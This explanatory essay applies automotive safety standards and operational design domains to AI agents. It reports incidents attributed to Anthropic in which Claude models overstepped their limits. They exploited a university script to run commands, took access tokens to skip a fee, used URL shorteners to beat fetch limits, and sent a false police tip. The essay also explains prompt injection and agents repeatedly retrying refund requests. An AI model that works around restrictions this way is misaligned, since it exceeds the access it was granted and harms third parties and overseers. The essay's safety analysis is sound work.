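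The rows cover different models and use different thresholds for what counts as an incident, so they do not measure the same thing. They do show how easily a large denominator can make a problem look negligible. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model without access cannot break into a real company's server. The figure of one in 120 million is therefore almost no evidence of what happens when a model is online. AISI's runs are better evidence, but with only 43 runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, and the results apply only to that exercise.

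The first scan also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A developer can therefore misjudge how often a condition occurs even in its own records. There is at least as much reason to expect a heavy tail of rare triggers on the web as on the road.

### Does the system have a safe fallback?

When the eye-screening model abstains, a specialist can take over if the patient attends the appointment. An agent often has an even easier fallback, because most of its work can wait. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

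*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends designing agents for high-stakes work so that they ask for clarification or abstain instead of making a confident error. This is sensible, but language models have often failed to abstain when they should, and stopping is not always harmless. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in neither place. Developers can reduce this risk by ordering the steps carefully, for instance by having the agent copy and check every file before deleting any, but this cannot reverse actions such as an email the agent has already sent.

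Refusal becomes dangerous when the model controls something that moves. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tests language models in vehicle control. Average response times were tolerable in some configurations, but the slowest responses and the refusals remained serious obstacles. The paper classes refusal as a hazard-relevant failure, along with acting on badly garbled speech and changing direction when the request was about speed. Its sample of 30 is too small to show how common these failures are, but it is enough to show that a car needs a fallback beyond declining when the model is unsure.

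Cutting the power makes many factory machines safe, but a humanoid robot without power may fall on someone. The subtitle of *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) refers to a "fail-passive gap".

### When somebody chooses the inputs

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate "feature abuse", and its definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm. This division works well enough for cars, because the weather is unrelated to weaknesses in a car's software, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attackers.

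The exclusion matters more for agents because the risk calculation depends on it. In the sum Σ p(c) × h(c) × s(c), the term p(c) is how often condition *c* occurs. Suppose one web page in ten million contains text that would make an agent reveal a password. A test on a million random pages has a 90% chance of missing every such page, and the average risk looks tiny. But an attacker can write such a page and send the agent a link to it, which raises p(c) to 1 for that agent.

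In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in a page or document that a model treats as instructions. Testing random pages for longer would not help much, because the attacker does not choose pages at random.

Inputs can also become adversarial without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a growing share of requests to companies' customer-service agents come from other agents acting for consumers. If each wording of a refund request has a 1% chance of getting a refund the company does not owe, an agent that tries 50 wordings succeeds about 39% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A person might give up after two tries. The agent's owner may believe the claim is fair.

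The premise holds better for eye screening, because patients rarely want a wrong diagnosis. Fraud is possible where money depends on the result, but a clinic can check who took the photograph and which camera they used.

For a general-purpose agent, a process based on ISO 21448 needs a security process alongside it. Some restrictions serve both processes. If an agent that reads unknown web pages has no access to confidential files, instructions hidden in those pages cannot make it send the files to anyone, however often attackers try. Deliberate abuse by users also needs more attention than it gets in a car standard, because few drivers use a lane-keeping system to harm people, but some people ask language models for help with fraud.

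### Agents that work around a restriction

A car can leave its ODD by mistake, as Waymo's cars did when they drove into closed lanes. In most of the cases in Anthropic's October report, Claude could not complete its task as given and found another way to do so. Besides the police tip and other form submissions, the report describes cases like these:

| Obstacle | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A scientific task required a tool on a university's website, which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach | Discovered that one of the university's scripts would hand over any file, obtained that script's source code and exploited a flaw there to run its own commands |
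| A state agency charged a fee for access to its data | Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |
| A tool for fetching web pages had limits | Claude used URL-shortening services to get around them |

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the map's server.

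Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's term for most of these behaviours, "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. For the police tip, however, Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, though it says this view may change. The company describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

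The model could have stopped, and stopping would probably have done little harm, but it did not stop. A safety argument therefore cannot rely much on a fallback that depends on the model's own choice. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended behaviour, is not yet sufficient by itself.

Long tasks make this weakness worse. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of taking an action outside its limits. Over a task of 200 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

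1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The steps of a real task are not independent, and an agent that meets an obstacle may be far more likely to exceed its approved limits at the next step. Improving the model may not prevent this. A better lane detector usually makes a car safer in the conditions where it already drives, but a model that is better at finding software flaws can also find more ways around a restriction.

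Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) describes the condition in its headline as guaranteeing control of the agents, which would be a much higher standard. In ISO's terms, the suspension is a functional restriction. Like keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, it is easy to enforce because the model does not have to recognise the boundary. The drawback is that Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

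The company also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. That is good evidence about known scenarios but little evidence about the next workaround. Waymo had the same problem with closed lanes after its June software update. Monitoring after release matters here as well. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic did not discover the police tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

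### Policies, model documentation and tool permissions

Developers of general-purpose models already set limits on approved use, though they seldom call them that. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It resembles a permissive ODD because it allows any use the developer did not think to prohibit. It is also mostly a declared limit. Under the EU AI Act, such a policy can help determine who is responsible when a customer uses a model for a high-risk purpose.

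Model documentation mainly reports how a model behaved in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes pre-release safety tests, including tests related to violations of the company's usage policy, and tests of computer use and coding. These results are useful evidence, like a lane detector's scores on summer and winter images. But a customer deciding whether a model is suitable for answering questions in Polish about airline refunds still has to work out which tests, if any, apply.

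Tool permissions can enforce a limit, because a model without a refund tool cannot issue refunds. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, such as an airline's support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. The agent's tool list is a restrictive definition, like the short list of treatments in the Utah prescribing pilot.

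How much a permission allows depends on what the tool can do. Permission to look up a ticket is narrow, but permission to use a browser includes shopping, banking and sending tips to the police. A rule about a tool's inputs can also fail to limit its effects. If software checks only whether a web address is on an approved list, and the list includes a URL-shortening service, a shortened address can redirect to any site. A stricter check would follow the redirect and examine the final address.

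Instructions are weaker than permissions, although the two can look similar when written down. Anthropic's list of things that Claude Haiku 4.5 must never do was a declared limit, addressed to the model instead of a customer. The statement in the cybersecurity tests that the model had no internet access described a restriction that did not exist, so it was not a limit.

### Guidance for cars and aircraft

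ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers learned models in more detail than ISO 21448 does. It deals with hazardous vehicle behaviour caused by errors or insufficiencies in AI components, and it links the work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the development of the model. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, and then derive requirements for the data. A dataset has its own life cycle, with specification, design, verification and maintenance, so a missing category such as snow should show up as an unmet requirement before anyone trains the model. The engineers then assemble the evidence into an assurance argument and keep it valid while the cars are in use.

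The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It distinguishes the whole system's operational domain from the ODD of its learned component, and calls for developers to trace parameters from one to the other. For a runway detector, a limit on the aircraft's approach angle would become a limit on how the runway may appear in the image. The guidance also calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the specified limits on both range and distribution. These two checks correspond to the two kinds of detector that a car needs, one for stated conditions and one for unfamiliar inputs.

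Both approaches would transfer well to an eye-screening model, because the developer knows the function, controls the training data and can freeze the model before approval. By contrast, a company that builds a customer-service agent on a supplier's language model did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect them, and the supplier may replace the model within months.

ISO 21448 partly addresses this problem in its section on the "element out of context", an idea it shares with ISO 26262. A supplier can develop a component, such as a camera, without knowing which car will use it, but must state its assumptions about that use. The car maker must then check that those assumptions hold. A model developer could do the same, for example by stating that it had tested the model only with tools whose actions a person could undo. A customer whose agent sends payments would then know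 that it needed more evidence.

### Can a general-purpose model have an ODD?

There is a strong case that a general-purpose language model cannot have a meaningful operational design domain (ODD). An ODD is useful because some conditions fall outside it. "Helping people with text, code and images" excludes hardly anything, so a monitor could never detect that the model had left its ODD, and a developer could not choose a representative test. Even the "unlimited" ODD of a Level 5 car is limited to roads that a typically skilled person could drive. That standard does not carry over to language models, because no typically skilled person does everything that people ask of them.

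The opposing view is that people use deployments, and that each deployment can have an ODD if its developer narrows the tools, users and tasks. For the airline agent, the operating limits might look like this (the details are invented):

| Attribute | Inside the limits |
|---|---|
| Users | Passengers who have logged in |
| Tasks | Questions about, and refunds for, the passenger's own bookings |
| Tools | Look up a ticket, issue a refund, pass the conversation to staff |
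| Refunds | Up to the price paid, once per booking |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Fallback | Issue no refund and pass the conversation to staff |

Limiting an agent to a few tools reduces the number of action sequences to test. An agent with 20 tools can call them in about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps, even ignoring the inputs it gives them. With three tools, there are 59,049 sequences, few enough to simulate every one. Ordinary software can also easily enforce the refund limit, whatever the language model outputs.

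Such limits restrict what the agent does much more than what it says. A passenger can still ask whether it is safe to fly after surgery, and the agent can give a wrong answer without using any tool. Its developer can add a filter for medical questions, but the filter has to recognise them, which raises the same difficulties as detecting unfamiliar inputs. The airline can therefore enforce its ODD fairly reliably for refunds, but much less reliably for advice.

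Narrowing an agent's scope also gives up some of what makes a general-purpose model attractive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a tightly restricted scope for straightforward work, such as answering standard customer questions and processing claims, but notes that this makes an agent far less general. A company that wants an agent to research a market, write the software and contact customers cannot limit it to three tools.

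The two sides are largely talking about different things. A general-purpose model has no useful ODD by itself, although a narrow deployment can have one. They still disagree about broad deployments. There, a developer may not be able to list the inputs or the tasks but can still limit the consequences by giving the agent a copy of the data, capping its spending, and requiring a person's approval before anything leaves the company. Approval requests have to be few enough for people to read each one. At two minutes each, 400 requests a day would take one reviewer more than 13 hours.

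The July test that produced the police tip was a broad deployment, in which the task could be almost anything a random page made possible. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions had a gap. If software had instead allowed only listed actions, such as reading, scrolling and following links, it would have blocked the tip form even if nobody had anticipated it.
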